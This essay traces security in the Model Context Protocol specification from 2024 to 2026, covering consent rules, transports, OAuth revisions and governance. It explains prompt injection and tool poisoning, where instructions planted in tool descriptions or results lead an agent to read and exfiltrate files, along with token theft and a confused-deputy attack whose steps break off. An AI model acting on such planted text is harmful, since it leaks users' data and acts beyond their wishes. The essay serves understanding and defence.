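# Security in the Model Context Protocol specification, 2024 to 2026

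## What the protocol is and what a specification can require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Before then, developers who wanted a chatbot to search a company's files or open a ticket in its issue tracker usually wrote a separate connector for each pairing of application and service. With MCP, they write one connector for each service, and any application that supports the standard can use it. The design draws on the Language Server Protocol, which did much the same for code editors and programming languages, and the first edition of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* credits it.

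Adoption was fast. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers and listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Cursor and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted MCP. By July 2026 the project's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post. These are the project's own figures, and download counts generally include automated builds, so they are better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

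A specification is the document that sets out which messages the parties exchange and what each party has to do. MCP's has been published in five dated revisions. Security is a concern in all of them because MCP connects text that anyone may have written to tools that act on a user's files and accounts, and the two are safer apart. The specification addressed some of the resulting dangers before attackers and researchers found them, and others only afterward.

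### One request, from the user and back

The host is the AI application that the user runs. It contains one or more clients, each of which keeps a connection to exactly one server, the program that offers tools and data. The Model Context Protocol documentation uses Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, as an example of a host. When the editor connects to the server for Sentry, an error-tracking service, it creates a client for that connection alone.

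Suppose a user asks a chat application about otters, having earlier connected a server that offers a search tool. (The otters come from the sample call in the July 2026 release post.)

1. The client asks the server for its tools with a message named `tools/list`. The server replies with each tool's name, the form its arguments take, and a tool description: a passage in ordinary language on what the tool does and when to use it.
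2. The host puts the tool descriptions into the model's input, together with the conversation and the user's question. This is where the model reads the tool description, before it has chosen any tool.
3. The model produces a request to use `search` with the argument "otters". It cannot run anything itself. The host receives the request and may stop to ask the user for approval.
4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the argument.
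5. The server runs the search and returns the result.
6. The host adds the result to the model's input, the model writes an answer, and the host shows it to the user.

Text from the server therefore enters the model's input twice, as a description in the second step and as a result in the sixth. When an attacker plants instructions in the description, researchers call it tool poisoning.

One design principle on the Model Context Protocol architecture page is that servers "should not be able to read the whole conversation" or see into other servers. The host keeps the conversation and each connection stays separate, but the model receives text from every server in the same input. *What Is an MCP Server?* (Mikelionis, 2026), a guide from a company that sells web data through its own MCP server, points out that the model can still copy details from the conversation into a tool's arguments and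 pass one server's result into a call to another.

### Local and remote servers

MCP has two standard transports, or ways of carrying messages. In the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a process on the user's machine, and the two exchange lines of text through standard input and output, the text channels an operating system gives every program. In the HTTP transport, they exchange web requests, and the server usually runs on somebody else's machine. The launch version of the specification's transport page included both, though the maintainers replaced its form of HTTP in March 2025. The launch version also recommended that clients support stdio whenever possible, and the November 2025 revision contains the same sentence.

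A stdio server has no network address, so a stranger on the internet cannot send it a request. The danger is the program itself, which usually runs with the user's permissions. An attacker could be whoever wrote the program, or anyone who can change it, a package it depends on, or the configuration line the host uses to start it.

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a workstation at Corelight, a network security company, where an administrator had pinned an MCP server to one exact release. The launcher kept that release fixed but fetched the server's dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the environment. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the cryptography library. In one week, the MCP servers on that workstation made more than 1,600 connections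 to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so a malicious package would have had that access too. Corelight found similar installation instructions for 23 of the 35 servers it reviewed. Those 35 came from two vendor catalogues and its own lab, so the share is a poor estimate for servers in general, but it is enough to show that the practice is common.

The risks are different with a remote server. Anyone who can reach its address can send requests, so the server has to establish who is asking and what they may do. A thief may present a stolen access token. A web page open in the user's browser may also try to send requests to an HTTP server on the same machine. The Model Context Protocol changelog for November 2025 clarifies that servers must refuse a request whose Origin header (where the browser names the website behind the request) is invalid. The operator of a remote server can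 change what its tools do at any time without touching the user's computer, but the connection alone does not let the operator run a process on that computer.

Neither transport protects the model from hostile text from a server, such as a tool description, because the model receives the same text over a local pipe as over the web.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, someone puts a sentence addressed to AI assistants in a web page or bug report. When a tool fetches that page or report, the sentence enters the model's input with the rest of the result, and the model acts on it.

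The reason is that a model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Applications mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool, but the marks are tokens in the same sequence. Training makes the model likely to give them weight, but no separate mechanism enforces the difference. Databases once had a similar weakness, which let attackers run commands by typing them into web forms. Programmers largely fixed that by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it reads the data and works out what to do next in the same computation.

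A second difficulty, which better training would not remove, is that users often want the model to follow outside text. When someone asks an assistant to "do what the ticket says", the ticket becomes a source of instructions. A filter that stripped every instruction from tool results would block the attack, but it would also prevent the assistant from carrying out that request.

Training can make attacks succeed less often, but an attacker can keep trying. Kasm's *Stop Writing Rules, Start Isolating Environments* concludes that a model cannot reliably tell a planted instruction from a legitimate one. Kasm sells isolated workspaces and so benefits from that conclusion, but the evidence it cites is independent of the company. Ari Marzouk, a security researcher, spent six months testing AI coding tools and reported in late 2025 that every tool he tested was exploitable. In one of his attacks,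 a planted instruction caused the agent to read a sensitive file and copy its contents into a second file, which linked to a format definition on the attacker's website. The editor then fetched the definition automatically, sending the data to the attacker in the request. Coding tools perform each of these steps in ordinary work.

Each additional server adds another source of text. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) cites a test by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, in which attacks on an agent with five connected servers succeeded 78.3% of the time. The article takes this figure from another vendor's blog and does not identify the model or the attacks tested, so I would not rely on it.

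An injected instruction arrives in a valid message, so no rule about message format will catch it. A specification can call for narrow permissions and human approval, which may limit what a misled model can do, but most of that work falls to the host.

### OAuth in one example

OAuth 2.1 addresses another danger, unauthorized access. It is a web standard that lets users permit a program to act on their account on another service without sharing their password.

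For example, a user might want her AI application to read her tasks in a project tracker that runs a remote MCP server. The application (the client, in OAuth's terms) opens a page of the tracker's authorization server in her browser. She logs in on that page, so the application never receives her password. She then gives the application permission to read her tasks. The authorization server sends the browser back to the application with a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for an access token, a string that represents her permission. The application attaches the token to each request, and the MCP server (the resource server) checks it before answering.

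Each handover in this chain can go wrong. A client may give its token to a hostile server that uses it elsewhere. An impostor may pose as a well-known client. A client that deals with several authorization servers may mistake one server's reply for another's. None of these problems is specific to AI, and firms that already run OAuth will find the concepts familiar, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes in its analysis of the July 2026 changes. The absence of a user is a newer problem. MCP's scheme assumes "a person with a browser at consent time", the maintainers write in the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 16 November 2026, but the caller is increasingly an agent running with nobody present.

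OAuth also does not stop prompt injection. If the model follows a planted instruction to delete every task, the client presents a valid token with the request, and the resource server has no basis for rejecting it unless the token allows only reading.

### MUST, SHOULD and what anyone can check

The MCP specification uses capitalized keywords as defined in BCP 14, a convention of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and MAY leaves the choice open. In the launch text, the words have these meanings only when capitalized. Its rule that hosts obtain consent before invoking a tool uses a lowercase "must", so it is not an absolute requirement under BCP 14.

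A MUST can also have no effect when it depends on a SHOULD. In the July 2026 revision, authorization servers SHOULD name themselves in their replies, and clients MUST check the name if it is present. If the server leaves the name out, a client can comply without checking anything.

Some requirements concern the message itself, so the receiver can check them when the message arrives. In the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request MUST have a string or integer ID, never an empty value. The same revision puts the tool's name in both the header and the body of a web request, and defines an error for when the two differ.

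Other duties leave no trace in the message, but a tester can still check them. For example, an observer can't tell from the traffic whether a client compared the authorization server's name with the one on record, but a tester can send the client a wrong name and see whether it continues.

Consent is harder to test because a host can send the same `tools/call` message whether or not it asked the user. A tester could confirm that a dialog appears, but could hardly confirm that the user understood it, which the launch text also calls for. That text, from November 2024, acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The Model Context Protocol documentation states a broader limit, that the protocol "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs" (large language models).

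MCP is a voluntary standard, and no one enforces even the requirements it marks as MUST. A host that skips a required check will often work just as well as one that performs it. In practice, compliance depends a good deal on the software development kits (SDKs) that developers use to build clients and servers, because developers do not have to decide to follow a rule that the SDK already implements.

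### The five revisions

| Revision | Main security change | Other changes that bear on security |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | Principles of user consent; no authorization scheme | Local and remote transports |
| 2025-03-26 | Authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Tool annotations: labels by which a server states a tool's effects, such as read-only or destructive |
| 2025-06-18 | MCP servers become OAuth resource servers; clients must name the server for which they want a token | Elicitation: a server's request, through the client, for information from the user |
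| 2025-11-25 | Client ID Metadata Documents, a published description by which a client identifies itself, become a recommended method | Elicitation through a web address; refusal of invalid Origin headers |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients must check the name of the authorization server when a reply contains it | Dynamic Client Registration, the older way for clients to sign up, deprecated; sessions removed |

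The maintainers celebrated MCP's first birthday on 25 November 2025 in Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025), so the public launch came 20 days after the date on the first revision.

Every revision since the first has changed authorization. The Model Context Protocol changelog for March 2025 lists the OAuth framework first among its major changes, and the June changelog explains that one of the new requirements is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. None of the four changelogs mentions prompt injection by name. This must be partly because authorization is the tractable half of the problem. It concerns messages between machines, and OAuth's designers had already worked out most of the remedies.

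The emphasis is arguably also right. Dhamsania reports a mapping of US National Security Agency guidance onto a list of ten MCP risks by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. Only two of the ten concern text that an agent reads and acts on; the other eight include credentials, permissions and identity. But the count doesn't measure harm, and one of those two may well matter more than several of the other eight.

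### Who decides

Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, recalled in the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) press release that MCP began as an internal project at the company. A small group of maintainers wrote and changed the specification. The Model Context Protocol proposal on succession names Justin Spahr-Summers and David Soria Parra as the lead maintainers in that earlier period, when they had the final say.

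On 31 July 2025 the project introduced a formal procedure for proposing changes, acknowledging that processes which had suited a small team were showing their limits (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anyone may now submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), find a sponsor among the maintainers, and take the proposal through draft and review. Maintainer seats belong to individuals, not companies, which the Model Context Protocol governance proposal justifies as a guard against capture by any single organization.

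On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation's board decides on money, members and new projects, while the maintainers keep control of technical direction. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) post on the donation, little changes for MCP. The Model Context Protocol governance page still lists Soria Parra as a lead maintainer, now with Den Delimarsky, and the lead maintainers can veto any decision by the other maintainers. Changes to the governance rules also need approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation's legal entity for its projects. A handful of maintainers therefore still decide whether a security rule uses MUST or SHOULD.

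The maintainers also decide when to publish each revision. The gap between revisions was 84 days in the spring of 2025 and 245 days between November 2025 and July 2026. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, after the maintainers dropped an earlier target of December 2026. A researcher who published a warning in the first days of December 2025 would have waited almost eight months for a new revision that could address it. Removing a feature takes longer, because a policy in the Model Context Protocol changelog for July 2026 keeps deprecated features in the specification for at least twelve months.

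### Leading and lagging

Two tests determine whether the specification led or lagged on a given danger. One is whether the text came before or after the public warning about the danger, or the deployment that exposed people to it. The order can differ for warning and deployment, since a rule may precede every published attack and still arrive when thousands of servers are already running on the older text.

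The other test is whether the text binds anyone. A binding rule uses a capitalized MUST and is addressed to a party that can carry it out. It binds more firmly if someone else can detect noncompliance. The consent rule of November 2024 was in the specification from the first day, but it is weak because its "must" is lowercase and nothing in the message shows whether a host complied. A strict requirement added later binds only the clients and servers whose developers move to the new revision.

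## The November 2024 specification: consent principles and no authorization scheme

User consent was in the first revision of MCP, 2024-11-05, though some accounts treat it as a later addition. That revision's overview page lists four security principles, which a blogger copied out on 8 January 2025 in *MCP What are Security and Trust & Safety principles in specification?* (2025), eleven weeks before the date on the second revision. The first revision had no standard way for a remote server to identify its callers.

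### The four principles

The Model Context Protocol overview of November 2024 groups its principles under four headings:

- User consent and control: users must consent to and understand all access to data and all operations, and must keep control over what the application shares and does.
- Data privacy: a host must have the user's explicit consent before it exposes the user's data to a server, and must not send resource data (the files and records that servers supply) elsewhere without consent.
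- Tool safety: tools amount to "arbitrary code execution", so a host must obtain explicit consent before it invokes any of them. Users should understand what a tool does before they authorize it.
- Sampling controls: users must approve every sampling request, in which a server has the client run its language model on the server's behalf. They should also control whether sampling happens at all, what prompt the client sends to the model, and what the server sees of the results.

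Sampling lets a server use a language model without an account with a model provider. The server sends a prompt, and the client runs it on the user's model and returns the answer. Under Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024), the server could also ask the client to include context from MCP servers in the prompt. A dishonest server might use that to obtain material from the user's other servers, which is presumably why the principle covers the results as well as the prompt. The Model Context Protocol draft of June 2026 omits this principle but keeps the other three.

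The specification's wording places several of these duties on the user, but in practice they fall to the host, because a user who approves something without understanding it has not broken a technical standard. The host has to explain each access well enough for an ordinary person to follow it.

### What hosts had to decide

Directly below the principles, the specification states that the protocol itself "cannot enforce" them. It says developers SHOULD build robust consent flows, document the security implications, apply access controls, follow best practices and consider privacy. These recommendations are so broad that most developers could claim to follow them.

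Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* makes the host responsible for controlling which clients may connect, handling the user's authorization decisions and enforcing the consent requirements, but it leaves much of the design open. Suppose a user connects a server with one tool that reads files and another that deletes them. One host might ask for approval once, when the user adds the server. Another might ask once for each tool, and a third before every call, showing the name of the file. The developers of all three could claim to have obtained consent, but only the third host gives the user a chance to notice that the model is about to delete the wrong file. It also interrupts the user most often, and people who see the same dialog many times a day tend to stop reading it.

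Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024), a page on the project's original specification site, somewhat favors the third host's approach. It recommends that applications ask the user to confirm operations and that clients show a tool's inputs before calling the server. But neither that page nor the overview states how long an approval lasts or whether it lapses when the server changes the tool.

### The human who can refuse a tool call

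MCP's best-known safety sentence also dates from the first revision. According to the November 2024 tools page, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool invocations. The sentence is the same in the July 2026 revision, where it is still a recommendation rather than a requirement.

The principles on the November 2024 overview page are stricter in tone than the pages on individual features. On each of the following points, the overview page has a lowercase "must" where the feature page has a SHOULD.

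| Action | Overview page | Page on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool | Hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool | A human SHOULD be able to deny the call; clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations |
| Sampling | Users must explicitly approve every request | A human SHOULD be able to deny the request; clients SHOULD implement approval controls |
| Giving a server the user's data | Hosts must obtain explicit consent first | Clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server |

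The operative rules are therefore the weaker, capitalized ones in the right-hand column. They are also narrower, since the principle covers any tool, while one of the client recommendations covers only "sensitive operations", which the page does not define. Letting users deny a call is also a weaker requirement than obtaining their approval. A host that starts the tool immediately and displays a stop button could arguably meet the requirement to let users deny a call, but could hardly meet the requirement to obtain approval.

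The SHOULD lets a developer decide for the user that there is good reason not to ask. There is a case for this wording, because a MUST would put every application that runs unattended, such as an agent that sorts invoices overnight, in breach of the standard. The maintainers also wrote, just above the warning, that the protocol does not mandate any particular form of user interaction. But they could have required hosts to ask unless the user had switched the prompts off, which would have left that decision to the user.

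The tools page sets absolute requirements only for servers, which MUST validate inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. The client's duties are all SHOULDs, including showing the user a tool's inputs, to prevent data from leaking out, and validating results before the model reads them. This division makes sense when a server's developer is honest but careless. But an attacker who writes a server will ignore the rules for servers, which leaves the user dependent on client checks that the specification only recommends.

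Those two client recommendations show that the maintainers had thought about leaks and bad tool results before launch. But the maintainers did not explain how a client should validate a result written in ordinary language, and nobody had a reliable method for dealing with prompt injection.

### A remote transport with no standard login

Model Context Protocol's *Base Protocol* (2024) stated that authentication (establishing who a caller is) and authorization (deciding what the caller may do) were "not currently part of the core MCP specification". The maintainers were considering ways to add them and, in the meantime, allowed clients and servers to negotiate their own arrangements.

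The lack of an authorization scheme mattered little for stdio, where only the program that starts the server is connected to its input. But the launch revision also defined a transport that used HTTP with Server-Sent Events (SSE), which let a web server keep a connection open and send messages over it. The client opens an SSE connection, the server replies with a web address, and the client posts all further messages to that address. The transport rules don't require the client to prove who is using it at any step.

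Suppose a company puts a server for its issue tracker on the public internet and gives the server a key to the tracker. If the company adds no protection of its own, anyone who finds the address can list the server's tools and call them, and the tracker will receive only the company's valid key. The rule that servers MUST implement "proper access controls" is of limited help because a server can hardly decide what a caller may do without knowing who the caller is, and the specification defined no common way to identify callers.

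The original transport page did not warn of any of this. A later version with the same revision date, Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2024), contains a security warning, so the maintainers seem to have added it after launch. According to the warning, servers MUST validate the Origin header on all incoming connections, SHOULD authenticate every connection and, when running locally, SHOULD listen only for connections from the same machine.

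The Origin rule is meant to prevent DNS rebinding, an attack on local servers that use HTTP. The user opens a web page on a domain that the attacker controls, and the attacker then changes the domain's DNS record to point to the user's own machine. The browser still treats the domain as the attacker's site, so it lets the page exchange messages with whatever program is listening on that machine, which may be an MCP server. Running a server locally therefore did not fully protect it unless it used stdio.

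The added warning also shows that a revision may contain sentences newer than its date. The January 2025 blog post removes that doubt for the four principles.

### Credentials in the configuration, and proxies

Without a standard scheme, operators improvised. In *Authentication*, discussion 64 in the project's GitHub repository, one commenter called authentication for local servers "essentially a solved problem" because the credentials could simply be built into the server.

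In a common version of this, the user creates an API key, a long password meant for programs, on the service's website and pastes it into the host's configuration file. When the host starts the server, it passes the key as an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives to a new process. The server does not need to identify the caller because it has only one user. This arrangement is simple and it works, but the key often stays valid until somebody revokes it, and other programs running under the user's account may be able to read the file.

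The maintainers later endorsed the practice in the March 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), under which stdio implementations SHOULD NOT follow the new authorization framework and should instead retrieve credentials from the environment.

Remote servers were harder to secure. An operator could invent a login scheme, but only clients that supported it could then connect, and MCP was meant to spare developers such private agreements. Another participant in discussion 64 had been looking for a secure way to share a publicly hosted server with his team. He advised others in that position to skip API keys and basic passwords and put a proxy in front of the server, a program that receives each request first and passes on only those it accepts. He warned that a simple proxy might not be enough for a large team or sensitive data. His own version checked users against Google Cloud's access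 controls, and he had come up with the idea about four hours earlier.

### From discussion 64 to the draft

A developer started the discussion after noticing that the specification did not cover authentication. He had seen a tweet about enterprise-grade support for remote servers and wanted to know what was planned. An early commenter explained that authentication for remote servers was difficult because every service has its own kind of credential, so MCP would need an adapter between its own scheme and each service's. The commenter suggested that MCP might need its own user identity, which could be paired with credentials for the services behind it.

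The maintainers replied that they had thought about the question, but "definitely not enough to bake something into the spec yet". They sketched a design but said it felt "a bit too bespoke" and suspiciously close to some variants of OAuth, so there was probably something better to agree on.

Other participants thought that this was OAuth itself. A developer who had worked on a similar project for months argued that an MCP server is best understood as a provider of resources, in which case OAuth 2.0 fits without much adjustment. Staff from Auth0, a company that sells login services, agreed that treating MCP servers as resource servers should help. (The maintainers adopted that model in June 2025, after first trying another.)

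The main alternative to OAuth was a proposal based on decentralized identifiers, a web standard that lets users control their identity without a central authority. Its supporters objected that the OAuth process was complex. They were themselves developing the method they recommended and had not finished the code. Auth0's staff preferred to start with OAuth in production, learn where it caused problems, and consider other approaches later.

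The contributor k6l3 then wrote a concrete proposal centred on OAuth, which a later commenter described as broadly in line with much of the thread. David Soria Parra built on it in a pull request (a proposed change to the specification's text), which he opened as dsp-ant (2025) on 8 January, 44 days after the public launch. He wrote that it "fills an important gap in the protocol". Authentication would be optional but standardized, and would be handled in the HTTP transport so that the protocol's own messages stayed the same.

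Reviewers supported the direction, though one, Jared Hanson, objected at length to how the proposal combined the MCP server with the OAuth server. Soria Parra merged the text on 29 January, and someone announced in discussion 64 that authentication was now part of the draft. The draft became a published revision eight weeks later, on 26 March 2025. The request for a proxy appears below the announcement in the thread, so the draft had evidently not yet given operators anything they could use.

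### Was a login scheme needed at launch?

The usual defence of the omission is that early servers were local. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, which an AWS engineer wrote with Anthropic's head of technical training, says that users at first downloaded servers and ran them on their own workstations. In this account, access became a problem when remote servers appeared, after the maintainers had formalized remote communication in March 2025. Descope, a company that sells login software, also says that early deployments ran client and server together in a controlled environment and did not need complex authorization.

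This is probably right about what most people did, and it fits the launch text's preference for stdio, although neither company gives figures. But it describes the design poorly, because the specification included an HTTP transport from the first revision. The architecture page lists "remote services" among the things a server can be, and its diagram places one of three example servers on the internet. The specification provided for the way the developer with the proxy was using MCP.

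The time the maintainers took is easier to defend. Four months from launch to a published framework is not long for a standard, and home-made login schemes often repeat mistakes that OAuth's designers corrected years ago. If the maintainers had published their first sketch in November, they would probably have had to withdraw it.

Delaying the HTTP transport until a login scheme was ready might not have achieved much, since the launch text allowed custom transports and operators who wanted remote servers could have built their own. But the maintainers could easily have warned operators that an open MCP server will accept calls from strangers. The warning they later added to the page takes up only a few lines, and they did not need to settle the argument over OAuth to write one.

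## The OAuth scheme of March 2025 and its correction in June 2025

Revision 2025-03-26 gave remote servers a standard way to identify callers. The changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), calls the new framework "comprehensive", and it covered every step from a refused request to a working token. But it divided roles poorly, because in practice a protected server also had to run a login system. Identity specialists objected within days, and the maintainers changed this in the next revision, in June.

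### The March flow, step by step

Take again the user who wants her AI application to read her tasks in a project tracker. The tracker runs a remote MCP server, and the application has never connected to it. Under the March 2025 authorization page from Model Context Protocol, the connection goes like this:

1. The client sends an ordinary request without a token. The server MUST refuse it with the status code 401 (Unauthorized), and the client then starts the OAuth flow.
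2. The client looks for the login system. It takes the server's address, discards everything after the domain name, and requests a metadata file from a fixed location there. The file lists the addresses for login, token exchange and registration. If there is no such file, the client MUST try three default paths on the same domain: `/authorize`, `/token` and `/register`.
3. The client registers. OAuth expects each client to have an identifier that the authorization server recognizes, and developers usually get one by signing up by hand. They can't do that for every MCP server in the world, so the March text recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client sends its details to the registration address and receives an identifier at once. (Later revisions prefer another method.)
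4. The user logs in through her browser and gives her consent.
5. The client exchanges the short-lived code from the login for an access token. A technique called PKCE protects this exchange.
6. The client repeats its original request with the token in a header. It MUST attach the token to every later request as well, even within one session, and MUST NOT put it in the web address, where server logs might keep a copy.

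The March page also allowed for clients that are not acting for a user, such as an agent that checks a particular store's stock. Such a client obtains a token with its own credentials, so nobody has to log in.

### What PKCE protects

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) guards against theft of the code in the fifth step. The code travels through the browser, and another program on the machine may intercept it before it reaches the application. A desktop application can't prove its identity with a built-in password, because everyone who downloads the application would have the password.

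With PKCE, the client makes up a new secret for each login. It generates a long random string, the verifier, and computes a hash of it with SHA-256, a function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

The client sends only the challenge with the login request. It sends the verifier later, when it exchanges the code, and the authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. A thief who has seen both the code and the challenge still can't produce the verifier.

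The March text required PKCE for all clients. But PKCE has a plain form, in which the challenge is the verifier itself. That form fails if an attacker sees the login request. According to *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), the November 2025 revision made the hashed form mandatory.

### An optional framework

These rules applied only to developers who chose to support authorization, which the March page marks as OPTIONAL. The page says that those who do SHOULD follow the framework over HTTP and SHOULD NOT follow it over stdio. An operator could therefore put an MCP server on the open internet with no login and still comply with the authorization page. The June revision has the same wording.

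The maintainers could have required authorization for servers that reach private data or act on someone's account, while leaving it optional for servers with nothing to protect, such as one that searches public documentation.

### A server in two roles

OAuth allows one program to be both authorization server and resource server, as in many large consumer services, but doesn't require it. A note in the March text allowed for a separate authorization server, but the discovery rule made this harder because the client looked for the authorization server only on the MCP server's own domain.

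Parecki (2025), in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, identified this rule as the main reason servers had to take on both roles. Aaron Parecki is director of identity standards at Okta, which sells login systems, and an editor in the working group that maintains OAuth. He published the post on 3 April, eight days after the March revision. Jared Hanson had raised a similar objection in January, before the maintainers merged the text.

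A developer with no login system had to write one to fill the two roles. Den Delimarsky, now one of MCP's lead maintainers, had difficulty connecting prototypes to GitHub and to Microsoft's Entra ID. In *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, published on den.dev, he argued that most developers are not security experts and shouldn't have to build an OAuth flow from scratch to offer a tool.

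Companies that already had a login system faced a different problem. Their employees typically log in through one identity provider, such as Okta or Entra ID, which the company uses to require a second factor, decide who may use which application, and cut off people who leave. The March text let an MCP server send users to such a provider, but the server then had to act as a client to the provider and as an authorization server to the AI application. It received the provider's token, issued a second token, and kept a record linking the two. It also had to check that the provider's token was still valid before accepting its own.

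A company with thirty MCP servers might have had to secure thirty of these token issuers. If one of them skipped the validity check, a former employee could keep her access after the company closed her account. *MCP Authorization is a Non-Starter for Enterprise*, a post from the software company Solo.io, makes the same objection, arguing that companies already have authorization servers and treat their back-end systems as resources.

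Parecki thought the burden was smaller than many people believed. PayPal had launched an MCP server whose authorization address redirected users straight to PayPal's ordinary login. The AI application needed no changes. But PayPal still had to run an additional token issuer, which is easier for a payments company than for a small firm.

He also rejected others' suggestion that the MCP server accept tokens directly from a company's identity provider. He thought this again confused the OAuth roles. He wanted each MCP server to have a corresponding authorization server, possibly run by someone else, whose tokens would work only at that MCP server. He wrote that a token that also worked at the company's ordinary API would be a bad idea. Anyone who stole such a token from the MCP server could use it at the API.

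### The June repair

Delimarsky opened a formal proposal on GitHub on 7 April, as localden (2025), under the title *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers*. In his first design, the server named its login system in the refusal itself. Parecki suggested a metadata document instead, using a draft standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published on 23 April as RFC 9728. (RFCs are its numbered technical documents.)

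The Model Context Protocol's June 2025 authorization page adopts Parecki's suggestion. When an MCP server refuses a request, it MUST tell the client where to find the server's metadata document. That document MUST name at least one authorization server, which can be anywhere on the web. The client reads the authorization server's metadata and continues much as before. The MCP server only has to check tokens.

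The other main change uses RFC 8707. When the client requests a token, it MUST identify the MCP server the token is for in the `resource` parameter. The authorization server can then include that identifier in the token as its audience.

| Question | 2025-03-26 | 2025-06-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the client look for the authorization server? | On the MCP server's own domain | At the address in the server's metadata document |
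| Who issues the tokens? | In practice, usually the MCP server | The authorization server, which may be separate |
| Must the client name the server it wants a token for? | No rule | Yes, in both the login request and the code exchange |
| Must the server check that a token is meant for it? | Only a general duty to validate tokens | Yes, and it must reject all others |
| May the server forward the client's token to another service? | No explicit rule | No |

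Parecki (2025) announced the new revision on the day of its release and thanked Hanson among the contributors.

The maintainers had a partial excuse for the March design because RFC 9728 was still a draft, although work on it had started in 2016. They had less excuse for omitting RFC 8707, which was already a published standard. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol still requires the metadata document from the June correction, and Dissanayaka's account of the July 2026 revision lists it among the absolute requirements for servers.

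It is less clear whether the June revision solved the problem for companies. AWS points out that a company can now run one central authorization server for all its MCP servers and connect it to its existing login, which gives the security team a single place to manage access. Solo.io objects that the June text still relies on anonymous client registration, which companies don't allow, and on standards that identity providers implement inconsistently. Solo.io recommends an MCP gateway as part of the answer and has an interest in the matter, but Delimarsky acknowledged much the same difficulty in den.dev's *The New MCP Authorization Specification*. If the authorization server doesn't support dynamic registration, either the client needs an identifier arranged in advance or the MCP server has to handle registration itself, which brings back part of the role that the June revision was meant to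 remove.

### One token at two servers

Suppose a company has two MCP servers that trust the same authorization server. One gives access to the company's files. The other books meeting rooms, and the contractor who wrote it hid code in it that copies every token it receives. An employee connects her AI application to the room-booking server and logs in.

Under the March rules, the client requests a token without naming a server. The room-booking server receives the token and presents it to the file server. The file server checks that the company's authorization server issued the token and that it hasn't expired. Both checks pass, so if the token's permissions are broad enough, the file server returns her documents. It has validated the token, as the March page required, but that page contained no instruction to check which server the token was for.

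Under the June rules, the client names the room-booking server in its request, and the authorization server records that name in the token. The file server MUST check the token for its own name, and it refuses the token because that name is missing. The contractor can still misuse the token at the room-booking server, but has much less to gain there.

The March design resisted this attack when each MCP server issued its own tokens, because the file server would not have recognized a token from the room-booking server. The attack requires a shared authorization server, which was already allowed under the March specification and became the normal arrangement in the June revision. Adding RFC 8707 was therefore partly a safeguard against a risk that the other June correction increased.

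The safeguard also depends on the authorization server, and the reviewers of Delimarsky's proposal argued about this at length. He gave the example of an unofficial Spotify server, run by an attacker, that refuses the client's request and sends the client to Google's login for permission to read the user's Google Drive. Without a check, the client obtains a valid Drive token and sends it to the fake Spotify server. If the client has to name the server it wants the token for, Google can detect the mismatch and refuse to issue the token.

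But one reviewer pointed out that many authorization servers ignore the parameter. Such a server would receive a valid request for Drive access, ignore the unfamiliar name, and return a code. Another option was to restrict clients by default to authorization servers on the same origin (roughly, the same web domain) as the MCP server. A participant objected that this would rule out third-party providers such as Okta. Delimarsky liked the idea of having the client tell the user which server was requesting a login, where, and with what permissions.

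The June text contains neither of these rules. The client MUST send the parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it, but the authorization server doesn't have to reject a name it doesn't recognize. In the meeting-room example, the file server's own check still protects the user. In the Spotify example, Google Drive's API may not make such a check, because it isn't an MCP server and MCP's rules don't apply to it. AWS claims that a lookalike server can't gain access to a user's accounts elsewhere, but this is true only if the authorization server acts on the parameter.

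Naming the server a token is meant for does not stop a thief from using a stolen token at that server. Delimarsky's proposal recommended tying each token cryptographically to the client that requested it. The June text leaves this out and recommends short-lived tokens.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The security page that accompanied the June revision describes how this can happen to an MCP proxy server, which connects AI applications to another company's API. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, has a copy of an early version of the page, *Security Best Practices*, which also describes the attack.

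A proxy for a calendar service, for example, identifies itself to that service with one fixed client identifier, whichever AI application is using the proxy.

1. A user connects her AI application through the proxy and approves the proxy on the calendar service's consent page. The calendar service stores a cookie in her browser so that it need not ask again.
2. An attacker registers his own client with the proxy and gives a return address on his own website. With dynamic registration, anyone can do this.
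3. He sends the user a link that starts a login for his client, and she clicks it.
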